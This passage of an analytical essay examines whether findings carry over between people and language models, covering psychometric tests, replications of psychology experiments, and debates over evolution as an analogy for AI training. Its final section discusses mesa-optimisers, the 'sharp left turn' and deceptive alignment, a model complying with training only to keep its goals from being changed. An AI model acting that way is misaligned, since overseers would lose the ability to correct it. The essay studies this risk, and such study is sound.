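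Even so, these experiments show that changing a model's role changes its answers and, in Serapio-García's work, also its behaviour. Meyer and colleagues, and Contreras, instead compared models with no assigned role. Both sets of results can be right, because a questionnaire can register a character written into the prompt and still reveal little about how two models differ without an assigned role. Serapio-García warned in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in a real task.

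A more recent favourable study is less convincing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models 13 items about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use. They report that the answers generally met the standards for validity, although LLaMA-2's answers to related items did not correlate strongly enough. To get varied answers, they chose the first answer at random and had the model predict each later one from those before it. This procedure encourages the answers to be consistent with one another, which is much of what the study set out to test.

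Some researchers want models to stand in for particular people in surveys. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) directly tests invariance for this use. A model received information about real people, such as their demographics or their memories of the COVID-19 pandemic, and answered a 60-item Big Five test as each of them. Depending on the information supplied, 10 to 15 items showed signs of a different loading for the model than for people, and 36 to 42 did not. The researchers had dropped the remaining items beforehand. Nearly all the items that differed had a higher loading for the model, which suggests that its answers followed the trait more closely than people's do.

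Equal loadings are the weaker form of invariance. They can justify comparing how a trait relates to other variables in the two groups, but not comparing the trait's average levels, because the intercepts a_i may still differ.

The factor structure of a model's answers can also look human by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents. For a questionnaire on engagement at work, the similarity between the human and model factors averaged .859, where 1 is a perfect match, but the average expected by chance for a questionnaire of that shape was .764. Only 27 of the 37 models did better than chance could explain. The study also found that the structure of a questionnaire on work performance did carry over to models, so the result can depend on the test.

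### How strict should the standard be?

Psychologists do not always meet the standard of invariance in their own work. Didenko and colleagues describe a dispute over the emancipative values index, which researchers use to compare how much people in different countries value things such as equality and personal choice. Sokolov found that the index as a whole is not invariant across countries, and that only the part about choices such as abortion and divorce is comparable. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and several other researchers argue that strict invariance is too much to ask. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations of invariance distorts the conclusions.

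So a failure of invariance does not by itself make a test useless for language models. It would be unfair to reject a test for differences that researchers tolerate between Sweden and Japan. But a scale that is not strictly invariant needs other support, such as evidence that its scores predict behaviour in each group. Jung and colleagues and Contreras looked for this evidence in language models without an assigned role and mostly did not find it.

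In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) proposes that the evidence required should depend on the claim. Suppose a model produces the words "I am anxious". A researcher who uses the model to label anxious messages from patients needs to show only that the labels are accurate and consistent. A researcher who claims that the model itself has something like anxiety needs evidence that its test score reflects such a state, and Lin notes that human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that can be harmed. Using the model in place of human participants requires showing that its answers match theirs even when the wording changes. Using it to explain human anxiety requires evidence that its internal processes resemble those in people.

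Lin recommends adapting psychological concepts to language models instead of assuming that the human versions apply. Contreras's guardedness is one such concept, which observers could recognise in what the models wrote but could not have learned from the models' answers about themselves. To find out how cautious a model is, a researcher should therefore give it requests that call for caution and record what it does. Experiments on people also often measure behaviour directly, so researchers can try to repeat them on language models without first deciding what a personality score means.

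## Do experimental effects found in people carry over to language models?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but before each real participant answered, several people secretly working with Asch gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time.

A researcher can test a language model for conformity by putting a group's wrong answers into the prompt. If the model also gives the wrong answer, it shows the same effect as people. A further claim is that the effect has the same cause, so that something in the model works like the pressure people feel to agree with a group. Someone might also claim that new findings about people will hold in the model. If psychologists discovered that people conform less when the others explain their answers, a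 developer who accepted this claim would expect the model to conform less too, without testing it.

Extrapolation requires this last claim, that the same process produces the answers in people and in the model. If it does, the answers need no S-node and the new finding should carry over. A developer who knows only that the effect matches can rely only on the record of past matches.

### Why a match is ambiguous

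Language models learn from text that people wrote. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) distinguishes two sources of social information in that text. One is people's own reasoning, as when they discuss what to buy or how to bargain over a job offer. The other is published social science, most or all of which is probably in the training data.

A model that conforms might therefore be imitating textbook accounts of Asch's experiment, or it might have picked up a general habit of deferring to majorities from the many people who do so in writing. The second possibility is harder to classify, because a model may have to compute something close to what people computed in order to predict what they write. Learning from text therefore doesn't rule out a process shared with people. Whether the two processes count as the same also depends on how abstractly we describe them.

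These explanations all predict the same result in the original experiment, but they can predict different results when a researcher changes the materials. A model that repeats what it has learned about a famous experiment may stop showing the effect on unfamiliar materials, or keep showing it after a change that would remove it in people. If the model and people share the same process, the model should respond to such changes as people do.

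### Evidence of matches

Many human findings reappear in language models. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and the sizes of the effects were distorted. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes, and an interaction is a difference in that effect between groups or conditions. Interactions matter for transport because corrections can depend on them. For example, the correction for New York's older population relied on the interaction between treatment and age.

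Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

The best-known evidence on experiments comes from a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. As Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains, they gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with each experiment's messages and questions, and asked how those people would respond. They predicted each effect by comparing the simulated answers between conditions.

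The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gave a correlation of .85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. In the *Nature* study, correlations stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have memorised the results. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 very large studies, though similar to those of expert forecasters.

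But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation can be high despite this kind of error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true value. A researcher could use such a model to choose which message to test, but not to decide whether the effect will be worth the cost.

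In this study, GPT-4 estimated how Americans would answer, and human forecasters did about equally well. The results show that GPT-4 contains a good deal of information about how people respond to persuasion. But a forecaster can correctly expect an advertisement to sway voters without being swayed by it, so the study doesn't show that the same messages would persuade GPT-4.

Other researchers have trained models specifically to match people. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They turned each participant's session into text, and Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that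 Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and generalised to tasks it had not been trained on.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues finetuned language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In completely new studies, their best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. Training on human behaviour can therefore improve how well a model matches people in experiments outside its training data.

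### Changing the materials

In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios appeared to match people's very closely, with a correlation of .95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by changing a few words or even a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions. The table gives average ratings before and after the change for people and for a small version of GPT-4.

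| Action | Change | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door before someone gets in | elderly neighbour → elderly mosquito | −2.4 → +1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigning to release prisoners | wrongfully convicted → rightfully convicted | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Setting traps | for stray cats → for rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

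People changed their ratings by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4 by 0.4. Centaur and the Llama model it was made from came closer to people, at about 1.2 points, but they often changed their ratings on different items. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 or more with the original wording, but only at .46 to .64 with the new wording. The correlation was .61 for Centaur and .64 for Llama, so Centaur's training on human choices had not helped here.

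The original correlations were also weaker evidence than they seemed. People rated every original scenario as either clearly bad or clearly good, with nothing between −1.9 and +2.4. A program that answered −4 to all the bad actions and +4 to all the good ones would have correlated with people at about .99. The correlations therefore showed little more than that the models could tell good from bad in familiar cases.

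Schröder and colleagues argue that this failure is to be expected because language models generalise to similar sequences of words, with no guarantee that they generalise to similar meanings. This fits the four models they tested, but all are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may well distinguish shaming from shaving. The argument also doesn't explain why Centaur's advantage extends to some new tasks. The study does establish that a near-perfect match on familiar items can coexist with large errors on items that differ by one word.

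An August 2026 preprint tested for imitation more directly. Some prompts told the model which psychology experiment it was in, and others presented the same task as routine work. The materials either came from the textbook experiment or were invented with the same structure. In the routine version of Asch's experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83% of the time with the original lines and 39% of the time with invented symbols. In some replies it stated the correct length but then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version.

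gpt-oss-120B showed the human effect more strongly than people did, but evidently for a different reason, since Asch's participants conformed without knowing what the experiment was about. The label may have helped the model recognise the experiment, or it may have worked as an instruction to conform.

Results differed for other effects. People are more likely to prefer a sure option when a choice is framed in terms of gains rather than losses. The model showed this framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment, but the effect was larger for an invented scenario than for the textbook one, which is hard to explain by memory of the textbook numbers. People also tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model never did. Most of these results come from a single model, but they are enough to show that replicating one human effect is weak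 evidence that another will replicate.

### Repeating whole experiments

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 well-known studies, including experiments on judgement, bargaining and group behaviour, and ran them on ten models. Each model took part in four ways: with no added description, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with details such as age and occupation, and with a full life story. Liu and colleagues then applied the original statistical tests to the models' answers. Their main score for a test is

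S = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

Here π_h is the probability that the effect exists in people, starting from even odds and updating on the human data, and π_a is the corresponding probability for the simulated participants. The score is the probability that the effect exists in both or in neither. It is close to 1 if the evidence strongly favours the same conclusion in both, and close to 0 if it strongly favours opposite conclusions.

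If the simulated data gave no evidence either way, π_a would be 0.5, and so would the score. All 40 combinations of model and description scored below that, from 0.13 to just under 0.50. Adding details such as age and occupation helped nine of the ten models, whereas telling a model to act as a human made some of them worse. Effect sizes also matched poorly. For one model given full life stories, they correlated with the human effects at only .33 and were more extreme.

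Liu and colleagues also found that larger models did no better. But most of the ten models were small or fast versions, so the study can't show how the most capable models would have done. The findings also don't contradict the *Nature* study, because predicting how a sample of Americans will answer is a different task from taking part in an experiment.

Some failures come from the way researchers adapt an experiment for a model. The August 2026 preprint describes three of these.

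In *persona dominance*, a model's answer depends only on the character that researchers assign to it. One experiment used models to test whether people are more willing to grant a burdensome request from someone who has done them a favour. With or without the favour, a model with an agreeable character granted the request every time, and one with a disagreeable character almost never did.

*Population collapse* occurs because repeated answers from one model are much more alike than answers from a group of people. People usually overestimate how many others share their opinion. The model appeared to underestimate this number, but only because nearly all the other "participants" were copies of itself and agreed with it. Collecting more answers from the same model would not fix this.

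*Safety selection* means that refusals remove some of the data. In an experiment on favouritism, the model had to divide points between members of two groups. In one condition, it refused 24% of the time without an assigned character, but only 2–3% of the time with one. The remaining answers with and without a character are then different kinds of sample, so comparing them may be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' study, refusals similarly fell from 4.8% when the model had no description to 0.3% when it had a life story.

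These problems need different corrections. Researchers can remove an overpowering character from the prompt and count refusals as results. But population collapse is a difference in the distribution of unmodelled causes, the many things that make one person answer differently from another. Researchers therefore need to put an S-node on the answers, even if the model and the average person follow the same rule.

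### What post-training changes

Most comparisons between people and language models can't show what causes a difference, because the two differ in almost every way. Comparing a base model with the assistant developers made from it is much more informative, because both have the same design and initial training.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made this comparison using Psych-201, a dataset they assembled of 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. It is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, and includes more studies of children and of people in different countries.

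Each entry is a written transcript of one person's whole session. In one experiment, for example, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it did not. The model receives the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability p to the key that the person actually pressed. Its error for that response is

−ln p

The error is 0.11 if the model gave the response a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. A lower average error means the model predicts people better. The best average was 1.557, for Qwen2.5-72B, which is equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21%. Some experiments have many possible responses, so 21% is better than it may sound.

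Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the open Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

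The gap has grown over time, although base models have become better at predicting people. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in those on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people often reason with rules of thumb that lead to mistakes, and that post-training replaces these with correct reasoning.

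Greater certainty can't fully explain why post-trained models predict human behaviour worse than base models. Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers, so they might score worse just for failing to reproduce the variety in human behaviour. If that were the only problem, the answer they give the highest probability would still be the most common human answer, and they would guess people's choices correctly as often as base models do, but they did so less often. The unusual format of the transcripts doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because putting them into the chat format that assistants normally receive made predictions worse.

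This is rare direct evidence of where an S-node belongs. Post-training is the only systematic difference between the two models in each pair, so it must have changed how the model turns a prompt into a response. Carrying a finding from a base model to an assistant therefore requires an S-node on the response. Carrying a finding from people to an assistant means allowing for this difference as well as whatever separates people from base models. The comparison shows only that base models predict people somewhat better than assistants do, which doesn't establish that people and base models share a mechanism.

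What the post-training rewards also matters. Further training on human choices moved Centaur towards human behaviour. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that were not in its training data and found an improvement of 0.28, about twice the size of the loss usually seen when models are trained as assistants. An analyst would therefore need to know what kind of post-training a model had received.

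The average gaps are small by the usual standard in psychology, where a d of 0.2 counts as small, and they are compatible with assistants behaving much like base models in most experiments. But an average over hundreds of experiments can be small even when the gap in one of them is large. Suppose 60% of people fall for a trick question, and a base model gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time but the assistant made from it only 5% of the time. The human effect has disappeared for that question, even if the two models differ little elsewhere. Binz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human-like biases in early models tended to give way to more rational answers as models received more post-training.

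Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts what a person did next, given everything that person did before. It does not test whether an experimental treatment has the same effect on the model as on people, which would require running the experiment on the model.

Describing the participant in the prompt, a common remedy, did not help. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis to the transcripts, which changed the predictions by −0.02 to +0.02. Gupta (2026) similarly reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", models built to stand in for particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

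### Prediction without explanation

If Centaur worked as people do, researchers could study it to learn about people and expect new findings about people to hold for it too. Its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads instead to a model of behaviour without cognition.

Their main reason is that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, but the method used to train Centaur rules out very little. If people's memories did become easier to recall over time, the same training would have produced a model that predicted it. So Centaur's fit to human data doesn't explain why the data look as they do. This is a good objection to treating the training method as a theory. The trained model does make definite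 predictions, though, and they can be wrong, as the reworded moral scenarios showed.

Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur were not given the same experiments. Many participants saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure, whereas Centaur received a written description that nobody had tested on people. A difference in behaviour might therefore come from the materials rather than from how people and Centaur process them, and a match might disappear if people had to read the transcripts.

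Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from a system's human-like behaviour that it works as people do. To show that the success of the language model Centaur doesn't support this inference, they looked at the two-step task, in which people learn which sequences of choices lead to rewards. Language models that lacked Centaur's training and had only looked up information about the task fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If quite different models can reach a similar fit, the fit can't show which of them works as people do. The result concerns one task, but the same reasoning applies to any task.

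Other critics suspected that Centaur barely used information about the tasks. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model might predict the next choice from the previous ones alone. Two earlier studies, each of four experiments, reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers cut the prompt down to past choices or removed the instructions.

Oh and Gobet tested this on many more experiments, using smaller models trained on Centaur's data. They kept the layout of the transcript and the record of past choices, but replaced what participants had seen, and the outcomes of their choices, with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information that the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments, which rules out the simplest shortcut. But a model can use the same information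 as a person and process it quite differently. Oh and Gobet say that such models are not theories of cognition, but are useful for estimating how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, so that psychologists can see how far their own theories fall short.

Reliable prediction in new experiments would be enough to tell whether a new human finding will hold in a model, but Oh and Gobet's results suggest that prediction is often unreliable there. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight of their models had nearly identical average errors, between 0.509 and 0.537, and a reproduction of Centaur with far more weights had an error of 0.524. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models' errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. All 14 models beat the best untrained base model on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. Larger models did better on the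 new experiments, so scale may help where further training on the same kind of data does not.

A researcher can usually run a new experiment on an existing model in an afternoon, and so doesn't need to extrapolate from people. If the behaviour is too dangerous to provoke, or the model hasn't been built yet, past successes in reproducing human results on standard psychology experiments offer little assurance that another finding will carry over, because post-training can change how a model responds.

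## Does anyone know which mechanisms separate evolution, human learning and AI training?

Finding out how training gives a model its goals is much harder than running an experiment on a finished model. Developers reward certain behaviour and hope the model will come to pursue what they intended, rather than something else that earned the same reward. To predict whether it will, people argue from evolution and human learning, two processes that have already produced intelligent beings with goals.

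Evolution and human learning seem to support different conclusions about AI training. Natural selection favours organisms that spread their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Human learning looks more encouraging. Children start with innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar or a parent's touch, and most grow up with fairly stable values, which they often keep even when something else would be more rewarding.

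### What the processes would have to share

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form of the evolutionary argument. It calls a process that searches for a system that performs well, as gradient descent does, a base optimiser. If the system it finds also searches through possible plans for ones that achieve some goal, that system is called a mesa-optimiser. Its goal can differ from the base optimiser's criterion, because the base optimiser judges only performance. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the developers could not tell which from its behaviour until it met a blue door.

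Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. People want food, company and sex, which used to go along with spreading their genes. Such substitutes are likely, they explain, because they are much simpler to pursue. A child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid stubbing a toe without having to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. They present the comparison as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

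Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, relies more heavily on the comparison with evolution. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour will not. As a precedent, he cites humans, who reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering and, once they could reason about genetic fitness, invented condoms instead of pursuing it. He also argues, without relying on evolution, that many kinds of training push a system towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers intended.

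For the evolutionary finding to carry over, both processes must

- select by outward performance, without checking the goals behind it;
- produce something that pursues goals of its own;
- make substitute goals easier to acquire than the intended one; and
- fail to correct those goals when circumstances change.

Applying the finding about human values to AI has different requirements. Brains and AI systems would have to turn rewards into lasting motives in a similar way. Their rewards and starting points would also have to be similar enough, and AI training would need a counterpart to upbringing. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. If people behave well partly because others can push back, their good behaviour may not carry over to a system that nobody can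 push back against.

### Did evolution shape values or a way of learning?

Critics of the evolutionary argument say that evolution never set anyone's values directly. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) compares the genome to the code that trains an AI system, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code.

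Byrnes argued against a forecast in which an automated search designs a human-level intelligence from scratch and the finished system then works without any further learning by that search. He thought people would design the learning algorithm themselves, as they always had. Automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as ones that recognise trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and are based on fairly simple principles.

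This is right about the code, since engineers wrote gradient descent and designed today's networks, but it is less clearly right about what the networks learn to do. Byrnes granted that an automated search had given GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the ability to learn, in a sense, within a single prompt, but he doubted that this would be enough. Models in 2026 get much further with methods of reasoning that no engineer wrote.

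Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, takes the objection further, arguing that humanity's sudden rise has an explanation that does not apply to AI. Brains learn far faster than evolution does: if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't delete their models after every small step, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to keep what their models learn.

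The figures are guesses, as Pope more or less says, but the argument requires only a very large gap between the two speeds, which seems a safe assumption.

His separate point about contraception is that people today grew up in modern cities, with brains that were learning all along, rather than growing up on the ancient savannah and then moving to a city. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are two training runs on different data, so comparing them does not show how a trained system behaves in a new environment.

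That is a good reply to anyone who treats modern life as a test of a system trained long ago. It is weaker against Hubinger and colleagues' narrower point, because ancient humans didn't care about genetic fitness either. Pope thinks this is to be expected when a process selects learners rather than what they learn.

Hubinger and colleagues had identified a related difference. Evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, and early humans could not have learned that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard, so fitness was hardly available to them as a goal. A language model can learn about its developers' intentions from its training data, but it can understand a goal without having it. Hubinger and colleagues call it deceptive alignment when a system works out what its training rewards and complies only to prevent further changes to its own goal. So the DNA difference removes one reason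 to expect mismatched goals, but deceptive alignment remains another.

### How much does a difference in mechanism matter?

Pope concluded that if the mechanism behind humanity's rise is absent from AI development, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. He compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers have nothing to learn.

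The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanisms nearly always differ in some way. He asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argued that anyone who saw this would surely worry less about AI, so what actually happened must be some reason to worry.

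Pope answered in the language of probability. Let G be the claim that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns. Pope holds that

P(human leap | G) ≈ P(human leap | not G) ≈ 1

because the arrival of culture would have caused the leap anyway. Seeing the leap then leaves the probability of G where it was. He found Mowshowitz's imaginary world close to impossible, and Mowshowitz agreed that if the leap was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so.

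Pope's conclusion depends on how sure he can be about culture. Suppose someone starts with even odds on G, gives Pope's account a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the leap had only a 10% chance of happening if both the account and G are false. The probability of the leap without G is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and seeing the leap raises the probability of G from 50% to about 65%. So for someone who doubts Pope's history, the leap is still evidence for G, although weaker evidence than if nobody had proposed an explanation.

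In the same exchange, Pope offers the closest thing in this debate to a transport argument. Pope says that one should build detailed causal models of human evolution and of AI development, use human history to update the first, and carry over to the second only what was learned about factors that appear in both. Shared factors may still have quite different effects, because the rest of the model differs. For example, if more optimisation produces more progress, we should expect a sudden leap in a species that has just acquired culture, but only a continuing trend in AI.

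The procedure is sound and Mowshowitz accepts it, but neither of them carries it out. Mowshowitz suspects that they really disagree about what the causal models contain, and that a comment thread is too short to settle the question.

### Newer versions of the analogy

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes still thinks that evolution is a poor match for AI training, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer, Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev designs humans to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, tests them in Africa, then leaves them alone until 2025, when she finds people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring video games instead of their surroundings.

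In the story, Ev designs a learner, as AI developers do, which answers Pope's main objection. Byrnes also argues that the surprises would continue long after culture arrived, because people keep inventing things that change their own environment. An AI system that could do the same might surprise its developers for the same reason.

Ev is fictional, but the evidence in the story is real. Human drives have changed little, while human behaviour has changed enormously. This evidence covers many generations, and over that span human learning looks less reassuring than it does over a single life. Byrnes says he has no wish to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be, but that whole cultures do seem to drift towards whatever triggers innate rewards most directly. He also acknowledges an important difference, which is that Ev ignored her creations for 100,000 years, while developers can test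 and supervise theirs.

Later in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the evolutionary argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, justifies the comparison on the grounds that evolution and AI training both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. It also warns against assuming that a model resembles the people it imitates, since one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

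*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, proposes dog breeding as the better comparison. Like AI developers, breeders choose which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings, and most dogs are friendly to people. The essay argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it makes directed changes to every weight instead of relying on chance mutations, and because a network can represent an idea such as human welfare, which a dog's genome cannot.

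The essay points out that nobody can choose what a person's brain finds rewarding, and that brains often reward cruelty. AI developers have an advantage here because they can choose the reward, but the reward doesn't fully determine what a model learns to seek. The maze agent's developers chose its reward and could still have ended up with an agent that seeks red things. The essay concedes that gradient descent generalises in odd ways, as when training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour much more widely, and that people's values don't usually change like that.

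Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this had brought back evolution's two levels, with slow training as the outer level and fast thinking as the inner one. Another replied that it had not, for two reasons. Training can reward or penalise the contents of a chain of thought, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. A model also keeps what it has learned after each chain ends, whereas an animal's offspring start afresh. Both differences are real, though the first matters only if developers do reward or penalise those contents.

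### What does each side know, and how?

AI training is the easiest of the three to describe because engineers wrote the code. Anyone with the code and the data can state the rule that changed every weight. But people understand only part of what the rule produces inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a model is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal workings. A system with a goal can behave identically in training to one that has only habits.

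Evolution's rule is also clear in outline, but researchers have to infer its effects on the human brain from fossils, genes and living species. In *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, Hawks explains that geneticists can often estimate when a genetic variant arose but mostly don't know whether or how it affects people's traits.

This leaves room for doubt about Pope's history. He says that evolution barely altered the brain's design while culture took off. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggests that human brains reached their present size about 300,000 years ago and became better organised over most of the time since, which bones would not show. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, another reply from October 2023, calls part of Pope's account misleading about evolutionary history and singles out his claims about what is lost when a generation of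 animals dies. Some learning does survive, since young songbirds learn songs from adults. Pope's argument may need only a large difference in degree between people and other animals, but nobody has measured when that difference appeared.

Human learning is the hardest of the three to describe, which is awkward for people who prefer it to evolution as evidence. Pope claims only that human learning meets a very low standard as evidence. He also says brains learn by a local process that does not use gradients, but neuroscientists have not settled this.

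Artificial networks normally use backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to a mistake. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain is unlikely to work this way. Standard backpropagation has to send errors back through connections that exactly match the forward ones, and there is no obvious way for a brain to arrange that. The objection is weaker now, because artificial networks can learn some tasks even when the errors return through fixed random connections. Theorists have also proposed several ways feedback between brain cells could approximate a gradient, but no experiment has established that the brain uses any of them. Pope can safely call the brain's learning process local, since a connection can respond only to signals that reach it, but a local process might still approximate gradient descent.

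Neuroscientists know more about reward. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead, and they fell quiet if the juice failed to come. This pattern matches the prediction error that many reinforcement learning programs calculate,

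δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward expected a moment ago, V(s′) is the future reward expected now, and γ discounts rewards that are further off.

Much later work supports the prediction-error account, but dopamine activity also varies with movement, and different cells respond to different things. In experiments on mice published in 2022, dopamine release better matched a rule that works back from a reward to its likely causes. Even if the prediction-error account is correct, it explains how an animal learns to expect juice, which is a much smaller question than how a person comes to value honesty. Byrnes describes his own work on the social drives behind such values as a sketch.

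| Mechanism in dispute | Evolution | Human learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Known: genes | Known: connections between brain cells | Known: weights |
| How it determines each change | Known in outline: random variation and unequal reproduction | Unknown: several rival theories | Known: gradient descent |
| What it favours | Inferred: traits that helped human ancestors reproduce | Inferred: whatever satisfies innate drives, which nobody has fully listed | Known to the developer: a chosen score or reward |
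| What carries over to the next generation or model | Known: genes. Inferred: how much culture early humans passed on | Known: some knowledge, through teaching and writing | Known to the developer: any reused weights, data and code |
| How goals arise | Unknown: how genes lead to particular values | Unknown: how rewards become lasting values | Unknown: when training produces goals, and which ones |
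| What restrains the result | Inferred: further selection, which is slow | Inferred: norms, institutions and other people | Known: testing and retraining. Unknown: whether they will be enough for more capable systems |

The third column has the most known entries, but how goals arise is unknown in every column, and this is the mechanism both analogies are meant to help explain.

### Facts or levels?

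Some of these disagreements are factual, such as whether human brains changed a great deal during the last 300,000 years and whether the brain approximates gradient descent. Better evidence could settle these questions, although the evidence about ancient brains may no longer exist. Whether a particular model has goals of its own is also a factual question, at least once people agree on what counts as a goal.

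Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because the writers draw different comparisons or look at different outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to gradient descent, and Byrnes compares it to engineers. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, compares it to the whole technology economy and AI research industry. He also measures evolution's success by the number of gene copies, and by that measure humans did very well, since there are billions of them. Soares judges it by whether people try to spread their genes, and mostly they do not.

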